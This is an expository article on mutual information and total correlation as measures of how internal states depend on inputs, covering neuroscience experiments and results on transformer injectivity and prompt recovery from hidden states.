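# Mutual information as a measure of how a model's internal states depend on its inputs

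## What do mutual information and total correlation measure?

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from the study of noisy communication channels, and neuroscientists later used it to measure how strongly a nerve cell's activity depends on the signal that drives it. Total correlation extends the idea from two variables to any number. Maltba, Zhao and Tartakovsky computed both quantities for a simulated neuron and its random stimulus in *Autonomous learning of nonlocal stochastic neuron dynamics* (2020). In machine learning, the same quantities could measure how much a trained model's internal states depend on a stream of inputs.

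A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit. The lists between the network's input and its output are its hidden states, or internal states. A language model typically has thousands of activations per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its prompt.

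Neuroscientists call the input the stimulus. It is written S, and the internal state is written X. S may be a whole prompt or a feature of one, such as its language. S is random because inputs arrive with certain probabilities, which make up the stimulus distribution. Every quantity below depends on that distribution as well as on the network.

### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure of uncertainty that met three requirements. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. It should grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely. And when a choice breaks down into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the parts. Only one formula does all this, up to the choice of unit:

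H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

This is the entropy of S, measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits, which is also the lowest average number of binary digits per letter that any code can achieve. Encoding the letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111 achieves this average.

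Conditional entropy, H(S|X), is the uncertainty about S that remains once X is known. To compute it, take each possible value of X, work out the entropy of S given that value, and average the results according to how often each value occurs. Mutual information is the drop:

I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X)

There is an equivalent form, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare credit to Robert Fano. It compares two probability tables. The joint distribution p(s,x) gives the probability with which each stimulus and each internal state actually occur together. The product p(s)p(x) gives the probability they would have if the two had nothing to do with each other. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the two:

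I(S;X) = Σ p(s,x) log₂ [ p(s,x) / (p(s)p(x)) ]

Writing p(s,x) as p(x)p(s|x) turns this formula into the entropy difference. The divergence form is convenient for continuous quantities such as voltages, where densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. Maltba and colleagues use this form with natural logarithms, so their values are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

### A unit that errs one time in ten

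Suppose the stimulus is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. A single unit receives it and outputs the same value with probability 0.9 and the other value with probability 0.1.

Before anyone looks at the unit, the uncertainty about the stimulus is H(S) = 1 bit. Suppose the unit then shows a 1. The stimulus was 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is

H(S|X) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

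and by symmetry it is the same when the unit shows a 0. The mutual information is therefore about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The divergence form gives the same number. The two matching pairs each have probability 0.45 and the two mismatched pairs 0.05, where independence would give 0.25 to all four, and 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53.

That may look low for a unit that is right nine times in ten. Shannon dealt with the same puzzle, using a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and corrupts 1% of them. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, rather than 990, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. With 50% errors, half of the digits still arrive correct by chance, but the rate is zero because the recipient could do as well by flipping a coin. Shannon also proved that the conditional entropy is exactly the extra information needed to correct the errors.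 An observer who could see both the stimulus and the unit would have to send about 0.47 bits per stimulus, on average over a long run, to let someone watching the unit correct all but a tiny fraction of its errors.

The figure of 0.53 bits depends on both the unit and the stimulus distribution. If the stimulus is 1 only a tenth of the time, the same unit's mutual information falls to 0.21 bits, mostly because there is less uncertainty to remove. If the stimulus never varies, the mutual information is zero. For communication lines, Shannon avoided this dependence on the input distribution by defining a channel's capacity as the largest mutual information that any input distribution can produce. This unit's capacity is 0.53 bits, reached when the stimulus is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a model's users choose its inputs, and they have no reason to choose the distribution that maximises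 mutual information.

### Four properties

Mutual information is zero only when S and X are independent. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log [p(s)p(x)/p(s,x)] is at most the logarithm of the average ratio, which is at most log 1, or zero. In its divergence form, mutual information is the negative of the first average, so it can never be negative. It is zero only if the ratio is 1 everywhere, which means that p(s,x) = p(s)p(x), the definition of independence.

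This property made mutual information attractive as a test for any kind of dependence. An ordinary correlation coefficient measures straight-line relationships, so it can be zero for a unit that responds equally to large positive and large negative inputs. Mutual information requires no assumption about the shape of the relationship. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, a review for experimentalists, call the approach model-independent for this reason, but they add that an information-based measure may not capture every nonlinear contribution. Mutual information also detects dependence only between the variables that go into the formula. Two units can together determine a stimulus even if neither carries any information about it alone, so finding zero mutual information for single units does not show that the layer is independent of its input.

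Mutual information is also symmetric. Since H(S|X) = H(S,X) − H(X), where H(S,X) is the entropy of the pair, the definition becomes

I(S;X) = H(S) + H(X) − H(S,X),

and swapping S and X changes nothing. The internal state carries as much information about the stimulus as the stimulus carries about the internal state. The price is that the number has no direction. For a network's whole input this hardly matters, as the wiring settles which way the influence runs. It matters more for a feature of a prompt. If most of the French prompts in a stream happen to be about cooking, a unit that responds only to French will have positive mutual information with the topic too.

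Relabelling either variable one-to-one leaves mutual information unchanged, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the values, not their names. A unit that is wrong 90% of the time therefore carries the same 0.53 bits as the one above. For continuous activations, a smooth and reversible change of scale multiplies the densities p(s,x) and p(x) by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Recording activations in thousandths of a unit, or rotating a layer's whole list of activations into new coordinates, therefore makes no difference. A thoroughly but reversibly scrambled copy of the input also has the same mutual information with the input as a legible copy.

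The last property is the data processing inequality. Suppose Z is computed from X alone, perhaps with some fresh noise, so that S influences Z only through X. Then I(S;Z) cannot exceed I(S;X). The argument counts the information that X and Z jointly carry about S in two ways. Write I(S;Z|X) for the extra information that Z gives to someone who already knows X. Then

I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z).

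Someone who knows X learns nothing more about S from Z, so I(S;Z|X) is zero. It follows that I(S;X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z). Since I(S;X|Z) cannot be negative, I(S;Z) cannot exceed I(S;X). Xie summarizes this in lecture slides for a Duke University course: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The two quantities are equal only when I(S;X|Z) is zero, which means Z keeps all the information X had about S.

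If the noisy unit's output feeds into another unit that also errs 10% of the time, the final output is wrong in 18% of cases, and the mutual information with the stimulus drops from 0.53 to 0.32 bits. In a layered network, where each layer computes its state from the one before, information about the input likewise cannot increase with depth. This applies to whole layers; a single unit deep in the network may well carry more information about the input than any single unit in the layer below, because it combines signals from many of them.

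### Total correlation

A layer has many units, and there is more than one way to extend mutual information to many variables. Timme and colleagues trace the competing measures to different readings of the two-variable case. Anyone who reads mutual information as knowledge gained about one variable from another arrives at a quantity called interaction information. Reading it as the gap between the actual joint distribution and an independent one leads to total correlation, which Watanabe (1960), in *Information Theoretical Analysis of Multivariate Correlation*, introduced:

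TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

Total correlation is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. For two variables, it equals mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the variables are independent of one another. For example, n copies of one fair coin flip have a total correlation of n − 1 bits (*Total Correlation*, documentation for the software library dit).

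Now put the stimulus into the group along with the units. By definition,

TC(S,X₁,…,Xₙ) = H(S) + H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(S,X₁,…,Xₙ).

Add the joint entropy of the units, H(X₁,…,Xₙ), and subtract it again. The terms then sort themselves into two groups:

[H(S) + H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − H(S,X₁,…,Xₙ)] + [H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)]

The left bracket is the mutual information between the stimulus and the whole set of units. The right bracket is the total correlation of the units by themselves. So

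TC(S,X₁,…,Xₙ) = I(S;X₁,…,Xₙ) + TC(X₁,…,Xₙ).

Cheng, Hao and Carin (2020) prove a more general version in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds*. If any set of variables is split into two groups, the total correlation of the set equals the sum of the two groups' total correlations plus the mutual information between the groups. The stimulus adds no term of its own here because a group of one variable has zero total correlation.

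The identity shows that total correlation is a flawed measure of dependence on the input, because it adds that dependence to any coupling among the units. Three arrangements of two units around the fair-coin stimulus illustrate this, with all values in bits.

| Arrangement | I(S;X₁,X₂) | TC(X₁,X₂) | TC(S,X₁,X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units read the stimulus, each with its own 10% errors | 0.74 | 0.32 | 1.06 |
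| One unit reads it with 10% errors and the other copies that unit | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| Both units show the same coin flip, unrelated to the stimulus | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Replacing a unit that responds to the stimulus independently with a copy of another unit raises the total correlation by almost half but lowers the information about the stimulus. The total correlation is nearly as high for two units that don't depend on the stimulus as for two that respond to it independently.

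Shared input and connections between the units both raise TC(X₁,X₂), so we can't distinguish the two from its value alone. The two independent readers have no connection, but their total correlation is 0.32 bits because they respond to the same stimulus.

The problem gets worse as the number of units grows. I(S;X₁,…,Xₙ) can never exceed H(S), the total uncertainty about the stimulus, but the coupling term can grow with every unit added. Suppose the stimulus is a fair coin flip and a layer has 1,000 binary units that each copy it perfectly. The total correlation of the stimulus and the units together is then 1,000 bits, of which one is information about the stimulus and 999 are dependence among the units.

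## How is a neuron's dependence on a random stimulus measured?

Because mutual information is symmetric, an experimenter can compute it from the neuron's side:

I(S;X) = H(X) − H(X|S)

H(X) is the entropy of the neuron's responses overall, and H(X|S) is the entropy that remains when the stimulus stays the same. Experimenters can estimate both by observing the neuron, without knowing which features of the stimulus it responds to, as long as they can present the same stimulus repeatedly.

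### A fly watching moving stripes

Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all alike, so a spike train (a sequence of spikes) can carry information only in the timing of its spikes. Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, measured this information for H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly's visual system. H1 fires more when the scene moves horizontally inward and less when it moves outward. The researchers immobilised a fly about 13 cm from a screen showing dark and light vertical bars. The bars moved sideways in a random walk, with a new step every 2 ms.

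Their procedure, the direct method, has four steps:

1. Cut time into bins of, say, 3 ms. Write 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without one.
2. Read the result as a series of "words". A 30 ms window gives words of ten digits. Count how often each word occurs over a long, varied stimulus, and compute the entropy of the words. This is the total entropy.
3. Play one stretch of the stimulus many times. Pick a moment in it, collect the words that begin at that moment on every repeat, and compute their entropy. Do this for every moment and take the average. This is the noise entropy.
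4. Subtract the noise entropy from the total entropy, and divide by the length of the window to get a rate in bits per second.

The average over moments in step 3 can replace the average over stimuli in H(X|S) because a long random stimulus includes a representative sample of motions. The noise entropy would be zero if H1 fired identically on every repeat, and all the variety in its words would then be information. If the screen had no effect on H1, its words would vary as much across repeats as over the whole recording, so the information would be zero.

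Using short words ignores any correlation between one word and the next, which makes both entropy rates a little too high, but using long words requires too much data. About 200,000 different 100 ms words are likely enough to matter, and recording each of them even once would take more than three hours. Strong and colleagues computed the rates for a series of shorter word lengths, where they had enough samples, and extrapolated to infinitely long words.

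With 3 ms bins, the total entropy was 157 ± 3 bits per second, not far below the maximum of about 178 bits per second for a neuron firing 40 times a second. Noise entropy accounted for about half of the total. The remaining 78 ± 5 bits per second, or 1.8 ± 0.1 bits per spike, was information about the stimulus. A fly takes about 30 ms to respond to what it sees. In that time, H1 provides about 2.3 bits at the average rate, enough to distinguish about five equally likely patterns of motion.

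These figures depend on the bin size, so Strong and colleagues repeated the analysis with bins from 800 ms down to 2 ms. The widest bins typically held thirty spikes, so using them amounted to counting spikes. The narrowest bins located each spike to within 5% of the usual gap between spikes. As the bins narrowed, the total entropy rate grew about fortyfold, and the information rate stayed at roughly half of it, reaching 90 bits per second. This is good evidence that the fine timing of spikes carries information about the stimulus. If that timing had been random jitter, narrower bins would have raised the total entropy and the noise entropy by the same amount, and the information would have stopped growing.

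Using words rather than single spikes also matters. For another experiment on H1, *Symbols and synergy in a neural code* reports that a single spike carried 1.53 bits of information. At 37 spikes per second, independent spikes would have carried 56 bits per second, but the whole train carried 75. An analysis that treated each spike separately would have missed the extra third, which comes from patterns of spikes.

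The direct method also works with less data. Strong and colleagues applied it to three minutes of published recordings from a motion-sensitive cell in a monkey's visual cortex and found about 2 bits per spike, using 5 ms bins. However, the method can't identify what the neuron encodes. The calculation relies on the stimulus being repeated but doesn't use any of its features, so 78 bits per second could concern the speed of the bars, their direction or some combination of the two.

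At any moment in a repeated stretch, the bars' current and earlier movements are both the same on every repeat. The 78 bits therefore include any dependence of the neuron's response on the earlier ones.

### A simulated neuron driven by noise

A recording of spikes gives no view of the state inside the cell. A simulation does, and Maltba and colleagues used one to compute the information between a random input and a neuron's internal variables. Their neuron follows the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a two-variable simplification of the standard four-variable description of a nerve cell:

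dx₁/dt = x₁ − x₁³/3 − x₂ + c

dx₂/dt = ε(x₁ + α − βx₂) + ξ

Here x₁ is the membrane potential, the voltage across the cell's outer membrane, and x₂ is a recovery variable that brings the cell back to rest after a spike. The constant c is a steady input current, α and β are fixed parameters, and ε is a small number (0.08) that makes x₂ change much more slowly than x₁. Without ξ, the neuron settles at x₁ ≈ −1.00 and x₂ ≈ −0.40. A large enough push away from this point causes a spike, in which x₁ rises quickly, then x₂ rises slowly and brings x₁ back down.

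The pushes come from ξ. Maltba and colleagues call it noise, but it plays the part of the stimulus S in this calculation. It has the form

ξ(t) = σ sin(√(2/τ) W(t)),

where W is a continuous random walk. The sine keeps ξ between −σ and σ. The correlation time τ sets how fast ξ loses its resemblance to its earlier values: once the process has settled down, the correlation between two moments falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every τ that separates them. Many models use white noise instead, which has no upper limit and no correlation from one instant to the next. It makes the mathematics easier, but Maltba and colleagues consider it biologically implausible on both counts.

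To compute the information, one needs the joint probability density of the variables. Imagine running the neuron a great many times, each time with fresh noise and a slightly different starting state. At any time t, each run is a dot on a plane with axes x₁ and x₂, and the density f(x₁,x₂;t) gives how thickly the dots lie at each point. Dots move, but they do not appear or vanish, so the density obeys the same kind of equation as dye in a moving fluid:

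∂f/∂t = −∇·(v̄f) − ∇·q

The first term on the right describes the dots moving at v̄, the velocity that the model's two equations give when ξ is zero. The second contains q, the extra flow of probability that the noise causes. There is an exact formula for q when the noise is white, but not when it is correlated, because the noise's current push on a dot is then related to its earlier pushes. Maltba and colleagues therefore approximated q in two ways, one derived from theory and one fitted to simulated runs. In both, the noise mainly spreads the density out, and the resulting densities are nearly the same. The fit needed about 40,000 runs, a fifth of the number required to estimate the density from simulation alone.

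The density f is enough to compute the information between x₁ and x₂. Summing f over x₂ gives the density of x₁, and summing it over x₁ gives the density of x₂. The divergence formula then gives the information from these three densities. Computing the information between x₁ and the noise ξ requires a density that includes ξ. Maltba and colleagues show that adding ξ and a companion process, which has a cosine where ξ has a sine, produces an exact equation in four dimensions. Solving it takes a lot of computation, so they recommend using simulated runs to learn a smaller equation for only the variables of interest.

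All the information values rose at first, as some of the runs began to spike. The information between the noise and the membrane potential then stayed nearly flat, as did the information between the noise and the recovery variable. The information between x₁ and x₂ oscillated, rising when the neuron spiked and falling as it returned towards rest.

Maltba and colleagues attribute the flat curves to the fact that the noise ξ affects the neuron's variables x₁ and x₂, but they don't affect ξ. This can't be the whole explanation, because a neuron might well be more sensitive to its input in some phases of a spike than in others. The information would then rise and fall even though the neuron never affected the input.

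They also computed the total correlation of x₁, x₂ and ξ. It includes the mutual information between x₁ and x₂, which oscillates with the spikes, so a rise in total correlation during a spike is not evidence that the neuron depends more on its input.

### What a single moment leaves out

All of these values compare the neuron's state at time t with the noise at the same time, but the state depends on all the noise up to then. In the model's equations, ξ affects the rate of change of x₂, which in turn affects the rate of change of x₁. The membrane potential therefore reflects accumulated past noise, and the present value of ξ is informative about it only because ξ resembles its own recent values.

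If ξ were white noise, its present value would be unrelated to its past, and so to the neuron's current state. The instantaneous information would then be zero, even though the noise was triggering spikes. The flat curves therefore depend on how long ξ stays correlated with itself as well as on how strongly it drives the neuron.

*Mutual information between in- and output trajectories of biochemical networks* (Tostevin and ten Wolde, 2009) gives an example from cell chemistry where the instantaneous measure misses the dependence completely. Signal molecules arrive at random, and detecting one converts it into an output molecule, which later decays. The signal and output molecules present at any moment come from separate, independent arrivals, so the number of one gives no information about the number of the other. But each output molecule appears exactly when a signal molecule disappears,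 so the output's history contains a good deal of information about the signal's history.

The remedy is to treat the whole history of the input as one variable and the whole history of the output as another. Dividing the information between them by the length of the record, and letting the record grow, gives the mutual information rate:

R = lim (1/T) I(S from 0 to T; X from 0 to T)

The fly's 78 bits per second is a rate of this kind. Reinhardt, Tjalma and colleagues (2025) write in *Mutual Information Rate* that the instantaneous value "does not provide a meaningful measure of information transmission". It misses any information in the timing and order of events. Adding up instantaneous values over time doesn't help, because successive values of a slowly changing signal largely repeat one another, so the sum counts the same information several times.

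That verdict is too harsh when the aim is to measure dependence rather than transmission, because a positive instantaneous value still proves that the two variables are related. Low and falling values are misleading, though. *Collective is different* (Tripathi, Dunkel and Skinner, 2025) models cells that signal to their neighbours while they settle into a pattern. The instantaneous information between cells sometimes fell as the pattern formed, and live imaging of developing fruit flies showed something similar. The information between the cells' full histories can't fall in this way, because a longer record contains the shorter one. Likewise, the dips between spikes in the FitzHugh–Nagumo neuron may not mean that it depends less on the stimulus at those times.

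Full histories are hard to handle, however, because even two moments require a much larger calculation than one. Maltba and colleagues note that their method could compare the variables at two times, but the equation for x₁, x₂ and ξ would then have six dimensions instead of three. A uniform grid with 1,000 cells along each axis, the resolution they discuss for the two-variable neuron, would grow from 10⁹ cells to 10¹⁸.

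One simplification is to assume that all fluctuations follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so that correlations alone determine the information rate. Reinhardt and colleagues tested this assumption on a simple system in which each input molecule makes output molecules at random without being used up. The Gaussian formula underestimated the information rate even when the molecules were numerous and their statistics almost Gaussian. If an input molecule makes one output molecule on average during its lifetime, the formula gives 0.21 nats per lifetime. A formula that treats the molecules as discrete gives 0.37, and it matched the exact results when the researchers varied the rate of output production.

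*Path Weight Sampling* (2022) introduced the simulation method that produced the exact results. The method generates many pairs of input and output histories. For each pair, it compares the probability of the output given that input with the output's probability averaged over all inputs. This avoids building a large table of densities, but it works only if the system's noise is known well enough to calculate the probability of any output history.

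A compromise is to measure the mutual information between a stretch of the input's history and the system's present state. *Reconstructing the information processing capacity of physical systems from noisy observations* (2026) describes this as a conventional approach for systems with streams of inputs, and notes that the result falls as the noise grows, as it should. In a language model, a hidden state late in a prompt can depend on every token before it, so comparing that state only with the latest token would repeat the mistake of comparing x₁ only with the present value of ξ. Using a stretch of history still gives only a single total, so it doesn't distinguish a system that stores a plain copy of its last input from one that stores different information about the past.

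### Forty-eight tones in the auditory cortex

Neuroscientists still compute mutual information one neuron at a time, often describing the response much more simply than the fly experiment did. Suarez Omedas and Williamson (2026), in *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy*, studied how background noise affects the coding of sounds in the auditory cortex of mice. In each session, they played 48 pure tones (eight frequencies at six volumes) 20 times each in shuffled order, for 960 trials. One session was quiet and another had continuous white noise in the background. A microscope recorded the glow of a protein that lights up when a neuron is active.

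For each neuron and trial, the researchers averaged the estimated spiking over the half second after the tone began. They expressed this average in standard deviations of the neuron's baseline activity and sorted it into bins 0.2 standard deviations wide. They then counted how often each sound produced each level of response and calculated the mutual information from these frequencies. Since all 48 sounds were equally common, the mutual information could not exceed log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits. With only 20 trials per sound, chance patterns inflate the result, so the researchers subtracted an estimate of this bias.

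Suarez Omedas and Williamson compared three groups of neurons: one in the cortex's upper layers, and two in a deep layer that send their output to different parts of the brain. Background noise lowered the average information per neuron in all three groups, most in the upper layers. They describe the deep neurons as more "noise-invariant", which is fair as a comparison, but these neurons lost information too, even though their average responses to the tones did not change significantly. Mutual information can detect such a loss because it depends on the whole spread of responses across trials, not just the average.

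The values for single neurons did not reliably predict how well groups of neurons would perform. The researchers also trained small artificial neural networks to detect a tone, or to identify its frequency, from the activity of 40 neurons at once. Background noise lowered performance for the deep group that sends signals to areas such as the thalamus and the midbrain, but made no significant difference for the deep group that connects mainly to other parts of the cerebrum. Yet single neurons in the two groups had not differed significantly in how much information they lost.

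Averaging over half a second also discards timing, which was very important in H1. The result measures how much information a neuron's average response contains about which of 48 tones was playing. It is suitable for comparing quiet and noisy sessions, but it may be much less than all the information about the sound in the neuron's activity.

### What these measurements rely on

In all three cases the researchers chose the stimulus and knew its distribution: a random walk, a bounded random process, or 48 equally common tones. The results are specific to those distributions. Strong and colleagues claim 50% efficiency only for the stimuli they used, and Suarez Omedas and Williamson point out that pure tones are a small part of the range of natural sounds.

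The researchers could also repeat the stimulus. The fly saw the same movement many times, and the mice heard each tone 20 times per session. In the simulation, many of the tens of thousands of runs had similar values of ξ, so they served as repeats and showed how much x₁ varied among them.

The number of variables was also small. H1's output is a single string of zeros and ones, the FitzHugh–Nagumo neuron has two state variables, and the auditory study estimated information for one neuron at a time. Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, had enough trials to estimate information directly from the responses of single neurons, but not of groups. They trained mice to report the position of a pole that touched their whiskers. For each neuron, they sorted the responses into "low" or "high"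 and measured the information these gave about the pole's two positions. The share of neurons with significant information rose from between a quarter and a third early in training to more than half at the end. For groups of neurons, they trained decoders to predict the pole's position and computed the information between the predictions and the true position, which gives only a lower bound on the information the group carries.

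Finally, H1 and the neurons of the auditory cortex fire slightly differently each time they receive the same input, which keeps H(X|S) above zero. The simulated neuron's equations, by contrast, determine x₁ and x₂ exactly from its starting state and the full history of ξ. The instantaneous measure leaves that history out, so the unknown past of ξ acts as noise.

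## What happens when the network has no noise?

Strong and colleagues computed the fly neuron's noise entropy, H(X|S), from the variation in its response to a repeated stimulus. A typical neural network does the same arithmetic each time it gets the same input, so its activations don't vary, apart from tiny rounding differences when the hardware adds numbers in a different order.

Some networks have noise during training, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. But the function that runs after training is typically deterministic, as *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) points out. A chatbot may answer the same prompt in different ways because the software draws each token at random, using probabilities the network computes. The draw happens after the network has computed its hidden states for that step, and the chosen token then becomes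 part of the input for the next one.

The noise entropy is therefore zero, and

I(S;X) = H(X) − H(X|S) = H(X).

Without noise, the input determines the hidden state, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the hidden state. That entropy depends mainly on whether the inputs are continuous or discrete.

### Continuous inputs

Suppose the input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a unit copies it exactly. If we sort the unit's values into two equal bins, they carry 1 bit of information about the input. With 1,024 bins they carry 10 bits, and with about a million they carry 20. The information grows without limit as we add bins, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. A unit that outputs only whether the input is above one half is also deterministic, but it carries 1 bit. The information is infinite only if the network gives different values to a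 continuum of different inputs.

In most noiseless networks with smooth units, the mutual information between the input and every hidden layer is infinite. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved this in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* for networks that meet two conditions. At least part of the input's distribution must have a continuous density, and the activation function (the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies) must never flatten out completely. The S-shaped tanh and sigmoid functions meet the second condition, as does the "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative values. The result holds for almost every choice of weights, meaning that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible weights. The ordinary ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, so it can merge a whole range of inputs, and the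 information may then be finite.

An estimate computed from a sample is usually finite even though the true value is infinite, so a researcher can't detect the problem from the estimate. Amjad and Geiger conclude that such an estimate "reveals more about the estimator and the dataset" than about the mutual information. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in their review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, call the mutual information vacuous for deterministic networks.

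### Discrete inputs

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and so is the mutual information between the prompt and the network's state. This information can fall below the entropy of the prompts, H(S), only if the network sends two or more prompts to the same state. For example, four equally likely prompts have an entropy of 2 bits. The information is 2 bits if they lead to four different states, and 1.5 bits if exactly two of them share a state.

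Without noise, training can move the network's internal states closer together or further apart, but the mutual information changes only when two states become identical or stop being identical. Amjad and Geiger cite an earlier experiment in which the information stayed at the logarithm of the number of data points throughout training. For 100,000 different, equally likely prompts, this value is log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits.

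### Why transformers keep prompts apart

Most language models are decoder-only transformers. They hold a list of activations for each token in the prompt, and a mechanism called attention gives each position a weighted average of information from earlier positions. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from the activations there.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different last-token states, even though some of the network's operations lose information. Averages lose detail, and layer normalisation removes the overall mean and scale of a list of activations, so many different lists become the same. But the possible prompts are only a finite set of points in a continuous space, so these operations can merge many points in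 that space without merging any two prompts.

A single unit with one weight w illustrates the idea behind the proof. If the unit computes tanh(ws), its outputs for inputs s = 1 and s = 2 are equal only when w is exactly 0, which has probability zero if w is drawn from a continuous distribution. The proof requires an activation function without flat stretches, because a ReLU unit would output zero for both inputs whenever w is negative.

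For a full transformer, the proof goes as follows:

1. The hidden state is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Each component of the network is of this kind, and combining such functions gives another.
2. Pick two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, that is, a set with no volume.
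3. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ in their last token or their length, switch off everything except the token and position information at the last position. If they differ earlier, make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch.
4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that merge any pair at all still have no volume. Random initial weights avoid them with probability one.
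5. A step of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights in training, can stretch and bend the space of weights. Except on a set without volume, it can't flatten a solid region, so the weights still have a smooth probability distribution after any finite number of steps and still avoid the exceptions.

Nikolaou and colleagues describe exceptions to the theorem that someone could build on purpose. If two tokens have the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network), swapping one for the other doesn't change the network's internal states. The theorem also doesn't cover rounding or non-smooth activation functions, but all 18 model families the researchers surveyed use smooth ones.

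The proof covers plain gradient descent, including versions that use a small batch of data at each step. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends it to Adam, a popular optimiser, and to each layer separately, but not to clipped gradients or low-precision updates, which are both common. The paper also notes that computers store weights on a finite grid. A finite grid has no volume either, so the theorem can't strictly guarantee anything about a stored model.

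Real models must map some different prompts to the same state. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) derives a general limit. If each token is represented by d numbers of size at most r, and the model can't distinguish values closer than ε, then prompts of m tokens can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different output sequences. A similar count applies to a single state. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B, the last-token state is a list of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and the model accepts much longer prompts than that. But nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that nobody would type, so for a deployed model the important question is whether any prompts it actually receives share a state.

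### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared the last-token states of all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found no collisions at any layer in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. The prompts with the closest states tended to be pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

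They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs for each of two small models. There were still no collisions. In a third test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages in front of the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word was "dog" every time, but the states remained distinct. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to the full list of next-token probabilities, so a model's complete output may also identify the prompt.

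Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, can cause collisions if it rounds the activations coarsely enough. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 8-bit or 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights gives a slightly different network whose activations can still take very finely spaced values. Von Strauss rounded the activations themselves, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. He found no collisions at 8 bits. At 4 bits, which allow only about 16 values per activation, he found 1,713 colliding pairs in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the deeper layers. He set the spacing of the values by the largest activation in the layer, so a few extreme activations could make it coarse for all the others.

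Even these collisions would hardly reduce the mutual information. Among 100,000 equally likely prompts, 1,713 colliding pairs would remove at most 0.03 of the 16.6 bits.

Random samples of ordinary text can miss the prompts whose internal states are most likely to collide. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, studied long runs of a repeated token. They proved that the last-token states for n and n + 1 copies become arbitrarily close as n grows, if information about position fades with distance. This happens because attention takes an average, and one more copy of the same token barely changes an average over many copies. The two states can still differ in exact arithmetic, but a computer will eventually round them to the same numbers. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision for sequences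 of about 50 ones. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

According to *TIDE* (2026), two rarely used tokens can also lead to nearly indistinguishable states in similar contexts, because they receive so little training that their embeddings stay small and noisy. This case is close to the exception for identical embeddings. In a Llama-type model with 1 billion parameters, the effect was more severe for number tokens and remained notable even in the final layer.

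### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own state, it should be possible to work backwards from state to prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this when it has the model's weights and one layer's states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials, and usually far fewer, because the algorithm uses gradients to choose promising candidates.

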